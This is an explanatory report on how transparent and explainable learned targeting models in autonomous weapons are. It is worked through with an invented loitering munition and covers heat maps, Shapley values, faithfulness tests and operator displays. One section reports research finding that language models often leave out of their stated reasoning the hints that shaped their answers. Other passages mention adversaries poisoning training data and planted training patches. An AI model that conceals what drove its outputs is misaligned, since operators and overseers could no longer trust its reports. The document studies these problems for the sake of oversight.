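# Transparency and explainability of military autonomous systems to commanders, the public and adversaries

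## What does it mean for a weapon to be transparent, and to whom?

An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. Older software followed rules that engineers wrote, but some of these weapons now contain learned models, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that engineers fit to data. People with full access to a learned model often cannot explain why it produced a particular output, so transparency has become a recurring demand in the UN talks on these weapons. A review conference in November 2026 agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a report by the Turkish news outlet Anews.

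Transparency here means that relevant information about a system is available to a specified audience. The definition has to include the audience because a weapon can be transparent to the army that owns it and to nobody else.

States have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon either. The definition above follows Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and is close to the US Department of Defense's. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft paper by two philosophers, call this the standard view and object that it is too broad because it includes landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles, whether mechanical or AI-driven, transparent or opaque. Narrower definitions can mislead. The British Ministry of Defence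 used to reserve "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. That statement depended mainly on how the ministry defined the word, so it gave readers little information about British weapons. The US definition may change too, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive that contains it, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports.

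### An example to work with

Suppose that a commander launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The munition is to search an area of 10 by 10 km for armoured vehicles, for 40 minutes. It carries a camera and an image detector, a learned model that engineers trained on labelled pictures of vehicles. For each object in view the detector computes a score, and if the score for "armoured vehicle" passes a threshold that the engineers fixed before launch, the munition dives. The weights do not change in flight. Nobody approves the strike. (The example is invented, and so are any further details about it.)

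At launch the commander knows the class of target and the limits of place and time, but not which vehicle the munition will hit, where in those 100 square kilometres, or in which minute. Boulanin and colleagues treat this as a general feature of autonomous weapons. The weapon applies force when its sensors register something that matches a stored target profile, so its surroundings partly trigger the attack, and the human decision comes earlier than it would with an ordinary missile. That decision rests on assumptions about what the area will contain later. For example, a family on a tractor could drive into the search area in the thirtieth minute, after the commander has made the decision.

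Fixing the weights before launch matters for testing. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that kept learning in the field almost certainly could not undergo the testing required before an army may use it.

The same detector could instead be used on an unarmed surveillance drone, where it draws a box around a suspected vehicle on an analyst's screen. This is a decision-support system, software that proposes targets or assessments to a human, who decides whether to attack. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses much the same contrast. The analyst can catch a false detection on the screen, while inside the munition it leads straight to an attack on the wrong object. However, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can make the analyst's review ineffective. A state can also assure outsiders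 that a human decides without explaining how. Israel has said that it does not use AI to select targets in Gaza without human involvement, but critics have found this insufficient because the government has released little about how its targeting software works.

### Written rules and learned weights

An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions. In a simple version, engineers write down the signal characteristics that count as a target, and another engineer can read that rule and work out beforehand which signals the missile will home in on. The rule may be bad, for example because a civilian radar with a similar signal might satisfy it, but a reader can see that danger without firing the missile.

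The munition's detector has no such line to read. To train it, engineers feed it a labelled picture, measure how far its score is from the right answer, adjust the weights slightly to shrink the error, and repeat this a very large number of times. They choose the pictures and the procedure, but not which features of a picture raise the score. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood on churned mud, the weights may respond to mud, and the detector will still do well on test pictures taken in the same fields. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former senior legal officer of the Royal Air Force, asks whether good test results are enough to justify operational use if the system may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons.

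How serious this is depends on how far the battlefield differs from the tests. Engineers speak of distribution shift when the conditions of use differ from the data on which they trained or tested the model. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Marijan (2025) gives the example of a reconnaissance system that has performed well in Ukraine and that an army then takes to a desert. The system's good record applies only to its operating envelope, the conditions of place, time, weather, target type and interference in which someone has shown that it performs. Holland Michel (2021) goes further in *Known Unknowns*, arguing that autonomous systems will inevitably suffer some failures that are impossible to anticipate.

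*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) notes that existing treaties do not separate weapons with learned models from conventional autonomous weapons, and argues that weapons with learned models need their own rules. Lundgren and Wood would keep the base definition neutral and let regulators add qualifiers, such as "self-learning", for weapons that have those features. The two positions can be combined fairly easily, because a landmine and the munition are both autonomous weapons but only the munition raises the problem of a model that nobody can read.

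### Transparency and the words around it

Marijan's main finding about the diplomatic debate is that governments mean different things by "transparency". Some mean disclosing information about how they test and evaluate their systems, which she calls external transparency. Others mean something narrower, which she calls internal transparency: that their own commanders understand a system and can intervene when it goes wrong. One government can use both senses. The Political Declaration that the United States launched in 2023 asks that methods, data sources and documentation be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel", which is internal transparency. At a UN meeting in March 2024, the American delegation praised the forum as a place "to promote transparency", which Marijan reads in the broader, political sense. A state can therefore keep a promise of transparency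 without publishing anything, if the promise was of the internal kind.

Several neighbouring terms need separating as well. The examples in the table all concern the munition.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Availability of relevant information about a system to a stated audience | The army gives its lawyers the full trial report and tells the public only that the munition exists |
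| Explainability | Degree to which people can get the reasons for an output in a form they can use | After a strike, software highlights the part of the image that raised the score |
| Interpretability | Degree to which a specialist can read and understand the model's internal workings | An engineer identifies a group of weights that responds to caterpillar tracks |
| Predictability | How well people can anticipate behaviour and effects in given conditions | From trials, the commander expects hits in open fields and misses under camouflage nets |
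| Traceability | Ability to reconstruct, from records, how engineers built a system and how an output arose | Investigators recover the training data, the threshold and the last image before the dive |

The technical literature uses these words inconsistently. Marijan herself describes explainability partly as a technical understanding of how a system works, which overlaps with the table's definition of interpretability. The distinctions are still useful because a weapon can have one of these properties and lack another.

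An explanation may be easy to follow but wrong. If the software highlights a turret when the mud raised the score, the explanation lacks faithfulness, meaning that it does not show what actually produced the output. According to *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), much explanation research is motivated by the hope that suitable explanations can substitute for transparency, which is probably out of reach. Marijan cites critics who call the result "ersatz understanding".

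A weapon may also be predictable without being explainable. According to Marijan, the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood thinks that predictability is what soldiers need, because someone who knows when a system will work and when it will fail, and acts on that knowledge, can use it lawfully and ethically without being able to explain it. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, starts from the requirement that AI should do what people expect of it, and do so for intelligible reasons. Marijan reports that Holland Michel prefers "understandability" to "explainability" because it covers the human's capacity to understand as well as the model's properties, and because it does not suggest that the machine is an agent giving its reasons. He also distinguishes technical predictability, which is whether a system performs as it did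 in testing or as its training data would suggest, from operational predictability, which is whether its users can anticipate what it will do in the field.

That division shows where Wood and Holland Michel may disagree. A track record gives the commander most of the information she needs if the battlefield resembles the tests, but little if it does not. In that case, some understanding of the reasons behind the system's outputs would help her judge which changes matter. For example, a detector that responds to mud will fail on sand, while one that responds to turrets may still work. Marijan quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who explains that such mismatches are common in war because adversaries have an incentive to push a conflict in directions for which nobody trained the system.

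Traceability is a more modest aim than explainability. An Israeli colonel, again in Marijan's paper, said that he was sometimes "satisfied with traceability, not explainability". He wanted to follow and monitor the critical steps of a process without knowing what every "neuron" was doing. This may well be enough to run an operation. Marijan doubts that it is enough to assign blame afterwards, since investigators must be able to tell a malfunction from a bad human decision.

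### Not knowing and not telling

Opacity means that people with access to a system still cannot tell why it produced an output, whereas secrecy is the deliberate withholding of information that someone has. If trials showed that the munition misses many vehicles under camouflage nets, classifying that result would be secrecy. The munition would be opaque if it dived at a hay baler and engineers with access to every file could not say why the baler scored above the threshold.

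Marijan lists secrecy and the difficulty of explaining a system's behavior as separate obstacles, and they call for different remedies. Declassifying the files would end the secrecy about the nets but would not explain the baler. Researchers with better tools might explain the baler, but the army could then classify the explanation. The distinction also applies to older weapons, since an army may fully understand how a landmine works and still keep the minefield's location secret.

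Outsiders find it hard to tell a state's secrecy from a system's opacity. A ministry that declines to explain a strike may know the reason and withhold it, or it may have no reason to give. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the combination of an opaque model and a secretive state a "double black box". Even when a state grants access, disclosure produces oversight only if somebody has the motivation and the skill to use it, a point Marijan takes from Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, two critics of the transparency ideal.

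### Four audiences

Which information is relevant depends partly on the law. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict and applies to autonomous weapons as to all others. Three of its principles come up often. Distinction requires parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

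A commander needs to know what the weapon will do where she plans to use it, including whether a particular valley, with its current weather and civilian traffic, is within the operating envelope, and what the munition tends to mistake for an armoured vehicle. A diagram of the network would not help her. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, whose scheme Marijan adopts, distinguish a real-time display of what a system is doing from a later explanation of why it did it. They expect the display to matter most when time is short.

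The legal reviewer assesses whether a state's armed forces could lawfully use a new weapon at all. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states bound by the treaty to carry out this review. Boulanin and colleagues derive three conditions from existing law. People must be able to foresee the weapon's effects reliably enough, administer its operation so that the effects stay within the rules, and trace those effects back to the humans responsible. None of the conditions explicitly mentions explanation, and lawyers can disagree about whether anyone could meet them without it. Boothby notes that commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons issued to them comply with the law, within whatever limits the review has set. Commanders therefore have little reason to look for weaknesses that the review missed.

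Members of the public, and the legislators and journalists who act for them, want to know whether their armed forces are using a munition, under what restrictions, how often it has hit the wrong thing and who is accountable when it does. Few of them want the weights of its detector. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish even how far humans were involved in individual attacks.

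An adversary wants to know what a weapon will do to its forces and how to defeat it. An honest answer to the first question can benefit both sides. If a rival knows that the munition attacks only armoured vehicles and stops searching after 40 minutes, it is less likely to mistake a malfunction for an escalation. Arrangements of this kind between rivals, such as notification or a hotline, are confidence-building measures, meant to reduce misreadings of intent. But Marijan warns that too much openness about how a system functions may show an enemy how to poison the system's data or interfere with its operation. For example, an enemy who obtained the trial result about camouflage nets would know to use nets against the munition. Yet the commander needs that result before she launches, the reviewer needs it to set limits on use, and a legislator might reasonably ask for it before paying for more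 munitions.

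## What can explanation methods reveal about a learned targeting model?

The trial result about camouflage nets shows what the munition does, but not why. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining why a model behaves as it does, mostly using civilian images such as X-rays, animals and shop goods. Their findings are relevant because the munition's detector would be the same kind of network, but few of them come from military data.

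### From a picture to a score

The munition's camera delivers each frame as a grid of brightness values, one per pixel. The detector's first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the frame. At each position, it multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives a large sum where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one. The layer sets negative sums to zero and passes the rest on.

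The next layer applies its own filters to those results, and after dozens of layers the network has a list of numbers for each region of the frame. The last layer combines that list into one weighted sum per class. If the sum for "armoured vehicle" is 2.2, a standard formula, $1/(1+e^{-2.2})$, turns it into 0.9. Engineers can take this score to mean that nine in ten such objects are armoured vehicles only if they have checked that the scores match real frequencies.

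An engineer with the model's files can repeat every multiplication behind a high score and still not know why the score was high. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 23.5 million weights, and no single weight stands for "turret" or "mud". Each weight contributes to the network's response to many patterns, and its effect depends on which earlier sums were negative and therefore set to zero. The full arithmetic is an accurate account of how the network produced the score, but nobody can use it as a reason. Explanation methods produce an account short enough to read, but they mislead through what they leave out.

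### Heat maps

A heat map colours each area of the image according to how much it influenced the class score, $F$. The simplest version uses the gradient, $|\partial F/\partial x|, which measures how sensitive $F$ is to a small change in pixel $x$. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the score falls. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from the last layers of the network, weights each by how strongly the score depends on it, adds them together and stretches the coarse result over the image.

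On a heat map for the munition, a bright area over the turret would be reassuring, while one over the churned ground would be a warning. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a German sensor maker and a research institute, gives a naval example. A ship classifier scored a whaling vessel 28% for "training ship", which the paper counts as civilian, and 20% for "patrol boat". Heat maps showed that the harpoon had raised the military score and the rigging had raised the civilian one, so an officer could see the source of the confusion. The organisations chose the picture as an illustration, and HENSOLDT sells such equipment.

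A heat map shows which part of an image mattered to a model, but not which property of that part mattered. Heat maps for a detector that responds to turrets and one that responds to green paint could both highlight the same tank. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes the same point about cues that overlap in an image, such as background texture and a colour cast.

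### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among the players. Here the players are features of the input and the payoff is the score. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ the score when only the features in $S$ are present. The credit of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

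The bracketed term is the change in the score from adding feature $i$ to the features in $S$. The fraction weights each $S$ so that the sum is the average change over all possible orders of adding the features.

Suppose the munition's camera records heat as well as shape, and the detector gives a score of 0.1 with neither feature, 0.5 with shape alone, 0.3 with heat alone and 0.9 with both.

| Order of arrival | Rise from shape | Rise from heat |
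|---|---|---|
| Shape, then heat | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Heat, then shape | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The two values sum to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Shapley values always sum to the full change in the model's output, a property called completeness. Completeness is weak evidence of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that any method with this property trivially passes a test that checks only the sum.

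The averages also do not show the interaction between shape and heat. Shape alone adds 0.4 and heat alone adds 0.2, but together they add 0.8. The extra 0.2 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it equally between them. A reader who subtracts heat's 0.3 from 0.9 would expect a cold tank to score 0.6, but it scores 0.5. If the threshold were 0.55, the munition would not attack a vehicle that the reader expected it to attack.

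The best military evidence in this field comes from this method. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) at China's National University of Defense Technology studied networks that recognise ten classes of target in radar images. The images come from MSTAR, a dataset collected by the American laboratory Sandia in the 1990s. The researchers divided each image into the target, its radar shadow and the surrounding clutter, then computed each region's share of the credit. Eight networks reached 93% to 98% accuracy on the test images, yet clutter received between 27% and 50% of the credit. In the most accurate network, clutter received 50% and the target 27%.

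This is the mud problem in real military data, because the training and test images came from similar scenes and the background differed between target classes. Evening out the brightness of target and clutter across classes reduced the clutter's share, but the larger networks still relied on its texture.

Such figures depend on what replaces an "absent" region, because a different filler changes $v(S)$ and with it every Shapley value. Li and colleagues used random noise, since a black patch resembles a radar shadow. Computation also limits the method. Three regions have only eight combinations to score, but thousands of pixels have so many that software has to sample them.

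### Counterfactuals, concepts and circuits

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have altered the model's answer. In the worked case, the threshold is 0.55. Removing the heat lowers the score to 0.5, and removing the shape lowers it to 0.3, so either change would have prevented the dive. Software that reports only one of these counterfactuals makes that feature look like the sole cause.

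Searching for the smallest change in pixel values that changes the model's output often produces a faint pattern of noise that no person would notice and nothing on a battlefield would create. Engineers can restrict the search to realistic edits, for instance by having an image generator erase a vehicle's turret. But if the generator also smooths the ground, that change may have caused the fall in the model's score.

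Concept-based methods explain a model's output through concepts that soldiers use, such as caterpillar tracks, instead of pixels. Engineers run pictures with and without tracks through the network and find the direction in its internal numbers that separates the two sets. They then measure whether a small step in that direction raises the score for "armoured vehicle". A finding that tracks raise the score in most pictures is easier to use than a heat map. However, the method covers only concepts that somebody thought to test, and an engineer who does not suspect that mud affects the score will not collect pictures of it. If most of the pictures with tracks also show churned ground, the direction found for tracks will partly represent mud.

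Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to trace the computation inside the network. One common technique trains a second, smaller model to break the network's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each corresponds to something a person can name. An engineer can then suppress the feature that seems to respond to tracks and see whether the score falls sharply. This is stronger evidence than a heat map because it changes the computation itself. But people name the features by looking at examples, and they can get the names wrong.

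Attribution methods can rank features with less computation than interventions, but their scores may be a poor guide to what each feature does. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP, a popular family of approximations to Shapley values, on 116 internal features of a language model. The SHAP scores correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with how much the output moved when the researchers changed each feature, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They showed no reliable relation to the direction in which it moved. An engineer who relied on such scores could identify an important feature and still not know whether it made an attack more or less likely.

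### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers have no correct heat map for a real picture, so they test faithfulness indirectly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and redrew the maps. A map that reflects what the network learned should change when that learning is erased. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared the resulting maps with the originals. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a popular refinement of the gradient, produced nearly the same map whatever the weights were, and its maps looked much like the output of a program that only detects edges.

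*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in reply that whether a method passes the test depends on the images used. When the researchers used composite images in which only one of several objects determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. The result also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the randomisation test on three detectors of the general type that a munition would carry. On their visual checklist, guided backpropagation scored 7 for one detector, 5 for another and 1 for the third. They judged only 15 detections by eye, so the exact scores mean little, but an army could not assume that a method validated on one detector would work on its successor.

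Some explanation methods still fail the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, randomised a network's final classifier and then its last block of features. Maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, still correlated with the originals at 0.75 and 0.81, while the correlations for Grad-CAM maps fell to 0.39 and 0.37. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers and reports a variant whose maps stayed almost identical, with a rank correlation of about 1.00.

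Passing the weight-randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, and the map may still highlight the wrong region. A more demanding check deletes the highlighted region and measures whether the score falls further than it does after deleting a random one. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, applied this check to software that detects AI-generated product photographs. On their final detector, 12 of 17 maps beat the random baseline for locally edited pictures and 8 did for fully generated ones. No Grad-CAM variant showed an advantage on either set, although Grad-CAM usually passes weight randomisation. On an earlier detector, which called 96 of 100 edited pictures real, no map showed an advantage. Filling the deleted area with an average value instead of a blur also reversed the result for one family of maps on that detector.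 *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that the size of the deleted pieces and the choice of class to track also affect such tests.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight image networks, from older designs to vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compute how the patches relate. Methods that ranked high on one network often ranked low on another, and the average correlation between rankings was 0.35. A standard faithfulness score was close to zero for every method, between −0.07 and 0.09, and could not distinguish between them. No method placed more than 60% of its map on the object itself, compared with 18% for a random map.

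That last figure is ambiguous, because a faithful map of a network that uses the background should highlight the background. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) has the same ambiguity. It found that some networks predicted well while their heat maps missed the annotated region almost entirely, either because the maps were poor or because the networks were using something else. It also found that larger networks did not reliably produce better-placed maps, so an army cannot expect larger models to reduce the problem.

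Planting a cue removes this ambiguity. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, adds a small white square to the top-left corner of every training picture of a car, so that the network learns to use it. On test pictures with the square, the peak of the Grad-CAM map landed on it in 100% of cases and the peak of the gradient map in 96%. On pictures without the square, the peaks still landed in that corner in 92% and 56% of cases. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained with a planted patch that misclassified a picture of a sheep with no patch. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. The cause lay in the training pictures, but Grad-CAM analyses only the test picture. So if the munition dived at a hay baler because of a quirk in its training set, a map of the last frame might highlight only the baler.

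Researchers do not agree on what makes an explanation faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that accepted definitions can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. In an invented example, a detector's score starts at 0.1, rises by 0.6 if it finds a turret, tracks or both, and rises by 0.2 if it finds heat, so a tank with all three features scores 0.9. If "faithful" means that the named feature is sufficient by itself, "turret" is the better explanation, because the turret alone gives 0.7 and heat alone gives 0.3. If it means that removing the feature lowers the score, "heat" is better, because the score falls to 0.7 without heat but stays at 0.9 without the turret, since the tracks remain. A procurement contract that requires "faithful explanations" without naming a test therefore lets the supplier choose a favourable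 one.

### Models built to be readable

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that engineers should stop explaining opaque models used for high-stakes decisions and build readable ones instead. An explanation that matched the opaque model on every input would be a copy of the model, and a simpler one must be wrong for some inputs without the user knowing which. The tests above give this argument considerable support. Rudin also denied that readable models are usually less accurate. When each column of the data has a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests, a short list of rules often predicts about as well as an opaque model.

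The usual objection to using a readable model instead is that individual pixels, unlike the columns of a table, have little meaning on their own. Nobody has written a short rule that finds tanks in raw images as well as a trained network does, and if a readable detector makes more mistakes, civilians may die as a result. A concept bottleneck model is one compromise. It first scores named concepts, such as "turret", "tracks" and "gun barrel", and then combines the scores using weights that a lawyer could read. The model loses accuracy if the list omits a useful concept. A learned network also still does the scoring, and it may respond to mud in the image rather than a turret.

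DARPA, the US defence research agency, tried to avoid the trade-off through its explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme sought models that people could understand without a large loss of performance, and it funded both readable designs and explanations for opaque ones. It produced a collection of software tools, and a retrospective by its managers concluded that no universal solution existed.

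Some of the accuracy that a readable model would lose may be of little use on a battlefield. In the radar study by Li and colleagues, a network with 2.6 million weights reached 97.2% accuracy on the test images, with 27% of the credit going to background clutter. A network with 27.8 million weights reached 98.2%, but clutter's share rose to 50%. With that much reliance on the background, the extra percentage point could easily turn into a loss in a different landscape. Neither network is readable, so the comparison does not prove Rudin right, but it suggests that an army should compare readable and opaque detectors on terrain absent from their training data before concluding that the readable ones are too inaccurate.

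### The stated reasoning of language models

Armed forces now also use language models for analysis, and these models can give reasons for their answers in plain sentences. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB outline a decision-support system of this type, in which an operator identifies an eligible target through a chat. The reasons are fluent, but the model generates them the same way as any other text, and they may omit the factors that led to the answer.

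Researchers measure this by adding a hint to a question and selecting the cases in which it influenced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 such cases from reasoning models, which write a long working text before the answer. Both the working text and the answer mentioned the hint in 32.4% of cases, only the working text did in 55.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint about two times in three. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that acknowledgement rates varied widely between model families, and that models acknowledged a hint less often when it applied social pressure than when it involved breaking a rule. In an intelligence cell, a note in the file that the colonel believes a truck is a missile launcher would be a hint that applies social pressure.

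These percentages depend on how researchers count. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* looked for keywords, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a text can mention a hint in a final check even if the hint played no part in the reasoning. It also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This may happen because, as *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests, the hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, each of which does affect the answer. *Thought Branches* reruns the model from different points in the text to find where the bias enters.

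An officer needs to know that the colonel's remark changed the assessment, and the objection would not help with that, although it is reasonable as a point about the word "faithful". A simple precaution would be to store the working text along with the answers. The working text mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but the answers mentioned it in only 33%, so an army that keeps only the answers loses most of the evidence.

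### One output and many conditions

All of these methods can be applied to a single output, such as one dive at a hay baler. But a commander planning a launch needs to know the detector's whole operating envelope, and even many explanations of single outputs won't show her that unless someone has chosen the cases to cover it.

Testing a model under changed conditions can reveal that it relies on a false cue, without any explanation method. The first detector that Kuturin and colleagues built scored 0.9999, on a scale where 1 is perfect, on pictures of products it had never seen. But the real photographs and the fakes were in different file formats. When the researchers converted the fakes to the format of the real photographs, the score fell to 0.7254. Ordinary testing had missed the problem because the test pictures had the same difference in format as the training pictures. The problem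 would probably have been hard to see on a heat map too, since the traces of a file format are spread over the whole frame.

Averages can hide failures even in a test of this kind. After repairing the detector, Kuturin and colleagues ran pictures through eight compression histories. The typical picture's score shifted by only 0.0001, yet 33% of the pictures crossed the decision threshold under at least one history. Similarly, a munition's average results over all weather could look excellent even if a third of the vehicles changed from "ignore" to "attack" in at least one kind of haze.

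Explanations can help engineers decide which conditions to vary when they test a targeting model. A technique called SpRAy computes heat maps for a set of pictures and sorts them into clusters, so that an unexpected strategy shows up as its own cluster. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* notes that engineers can also apply it to deeper layers of the network, where overlapping cues are easier to separate. Suppose the heat maps in one cluster of tank pictures highlight mainly the ground. The engineers would then photograph the same tanks on sand, concrete and snow. If the scores drop on sand, the commander has a limit she can apply before launch, even if no one has correctly explained why the model responds to the ground.

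## What must commanders and operators understand, and do explanations help them?

Before launch, a commander needs to know the munition's limits, such as "do not use on sand", and its error rates in conditions like those of her search area. She also needs an estimate of what a hit will do to anyone near the target, and a way to stop the mission. The UNIDIR study *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) reprints excerpts from the UN talks that contain much the same list: commanders should have information about the potential targets, the weapon's capabilities and the context, and should be able to assess the weapon's effects before they use it.

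Delegates at the talks noted that every weapon may have a point after which nobody can intervene. For the munition, that point might come in the last seconds of the dive, or right after launch if the enemy jams the radio link. So the commander also needs to know what the munition does when it loses the link, and to decide whether she would still launch if she could not call it back.

Suppose the munition sends video to an operator who can abort an attack but does not approve targets. Once the munition has picked a vehicle and started to dive, average error rates are of little use to him. He needs to know its state (position, battery and link quality), its intention (which object it is about to attack) and its uncertainty (for instance, that the score barely passed the threshold, or that haze has moved in and nobody has tested the detector in haze).

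### How many of the detections are civilian?

Suppose the search area contains 10 armoured vehicles and 500 civilian ones. In trials on similar terrain, the detector found 95% of armoured vehicles and mistook 1% of civilian vehicles for armoured ones. Most people would call that an accurate detector. Let $A$ and $C$ be the numbers of armoured and civilian vehicles, $d$ the share of armoured vehicles that the detector finds and $f$ the share of civilian vehicles that it misidentifies. The expected share of civilian vehicles among its detections is

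$$\frac{fC}{fC+dA}=\frac{0.01\times 500}{0.01\times 500+0.95\times 10}=\frac{5}{14.5}\approx 34\%$$

The munition dives at the first object that passes the threshold, so if it comes across the vehicles in random order, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is about one in three. The table shows how changing one factor affects that chance.

| Situation | Correct detections | False detections | Civilian share |
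|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.5 | 5 | 34% |
| Detector finds 99% of armoured vehicles | 9.9 | 5 | 34% |
| Detector misidentifies 0.5% of civilian vehicles | 9.5 | 2.5 | 21% |
| Haze raises misidentification to 3% | 9.5 | 15 | 61% |
| Only 50 civilian vehicles are in the area | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Eight of the armoured vehicles have left | 1.9 | 5 | 72% |

Making the detector better at finding armour hardly changes the risk to civilians. Launching when the roads are nearly empty reduces that risk more than halving the misidentification rate does, and the commander can choose the launch time herself. The last row is the most worrying because the detector is unchanged, but the armour drove off after the last reconnaissance flight, so most of the detections are now civilian.

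A heat map would not have warned her, because it explains a single detection and the munition detects nothing until after the launch decision. Even a completely accurate explanation of the detector would not include the number of tractors in the valley. Heat maps can help engineers judge beforehand whether the 1% rate is likely to hold in a new landscape, but the commander needs the rate itself, with a realistic range of uncertainty.

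If the 1% comes from a trial in which the detector misidentified 5 of 500 civilian vehicles, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the civilian share could be anywhere from 15% to 55%. She should also ask whether the 1% is the error rate per vehicle or per look. If it is per look and the munition looks at each vehicle ten times, independent errors would add up to about 48 misidentified vehicles instead of 5. Successive frames of the same tractor are very similar, so the errors are not independent and the true number is probably between 5 and 48.

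The same arithmetic applies to scores on an operator's screen. Puscas criticises proposals to show figures such as an 87% probability that an object is a legitimate target. She asks whether 87% is enough to attack and what the other 13% means. The answer depends partly on the mix of vehicles. Suppose the engineers checked the scores on a test set with equal numbers of armoured and civilian vehicles. In that set, a score of 87% meant odds of about 6.7 to 1 that a vehicle was armoured. In the valley, civilian vehicles outnumber armoured ones by 50 to 1. If each type of vehicle looks as it did in the tests, the odds fall to 6.7 to 50, a probability of about 12%. An operator who relied on the 87% would be badly wrong, even though the display had reproduced the network's output correctly.

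### The transparency-level model

The best-known scheme for deciding what to put on an operator's screen comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) start from the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, then comprehends what they mean together, then projects what will happen next. Chen and colleagues ask what an interface must show about a machine, or "agent", to support each step.

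- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing: its goal, current state, progress and proposed action. For the munition, this could be a map with its position, the search area, the minutes remaining and a box around the object it is tracking.
- Level 2 covers why: the agent's reasoning and the constraints it took into account. In one of their examples, software proposes which of several uncrewed vehicles to send. The size of each icon shows how soon the vehicle could arrive and the opacity shows how well its equipment suits the task, so the operator can see why the software passed over the nearest one.
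- Level 3 covers what will happen: the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty. The munition's operator might see the expected point of impact, together with a warning that visibility is worse than in any trial.

Endsley's levels build on each other, whereas Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate kinds of information and suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only levels 1 and 3. This separation is important for learned models, although the paper does not discuss it in those terms. Sensors and test records can supply levels 1 and 3, but level 2 requires an accurate account of why the system produced its output. A route planner that weighs fuel, time and exposure to fire can give one, because engineers defined those quantities and the software can display which of them determined the route. The munition's detector has no such predefined quantities, so its level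 2 would have to be something like a heat map, which may not show what produced the score.

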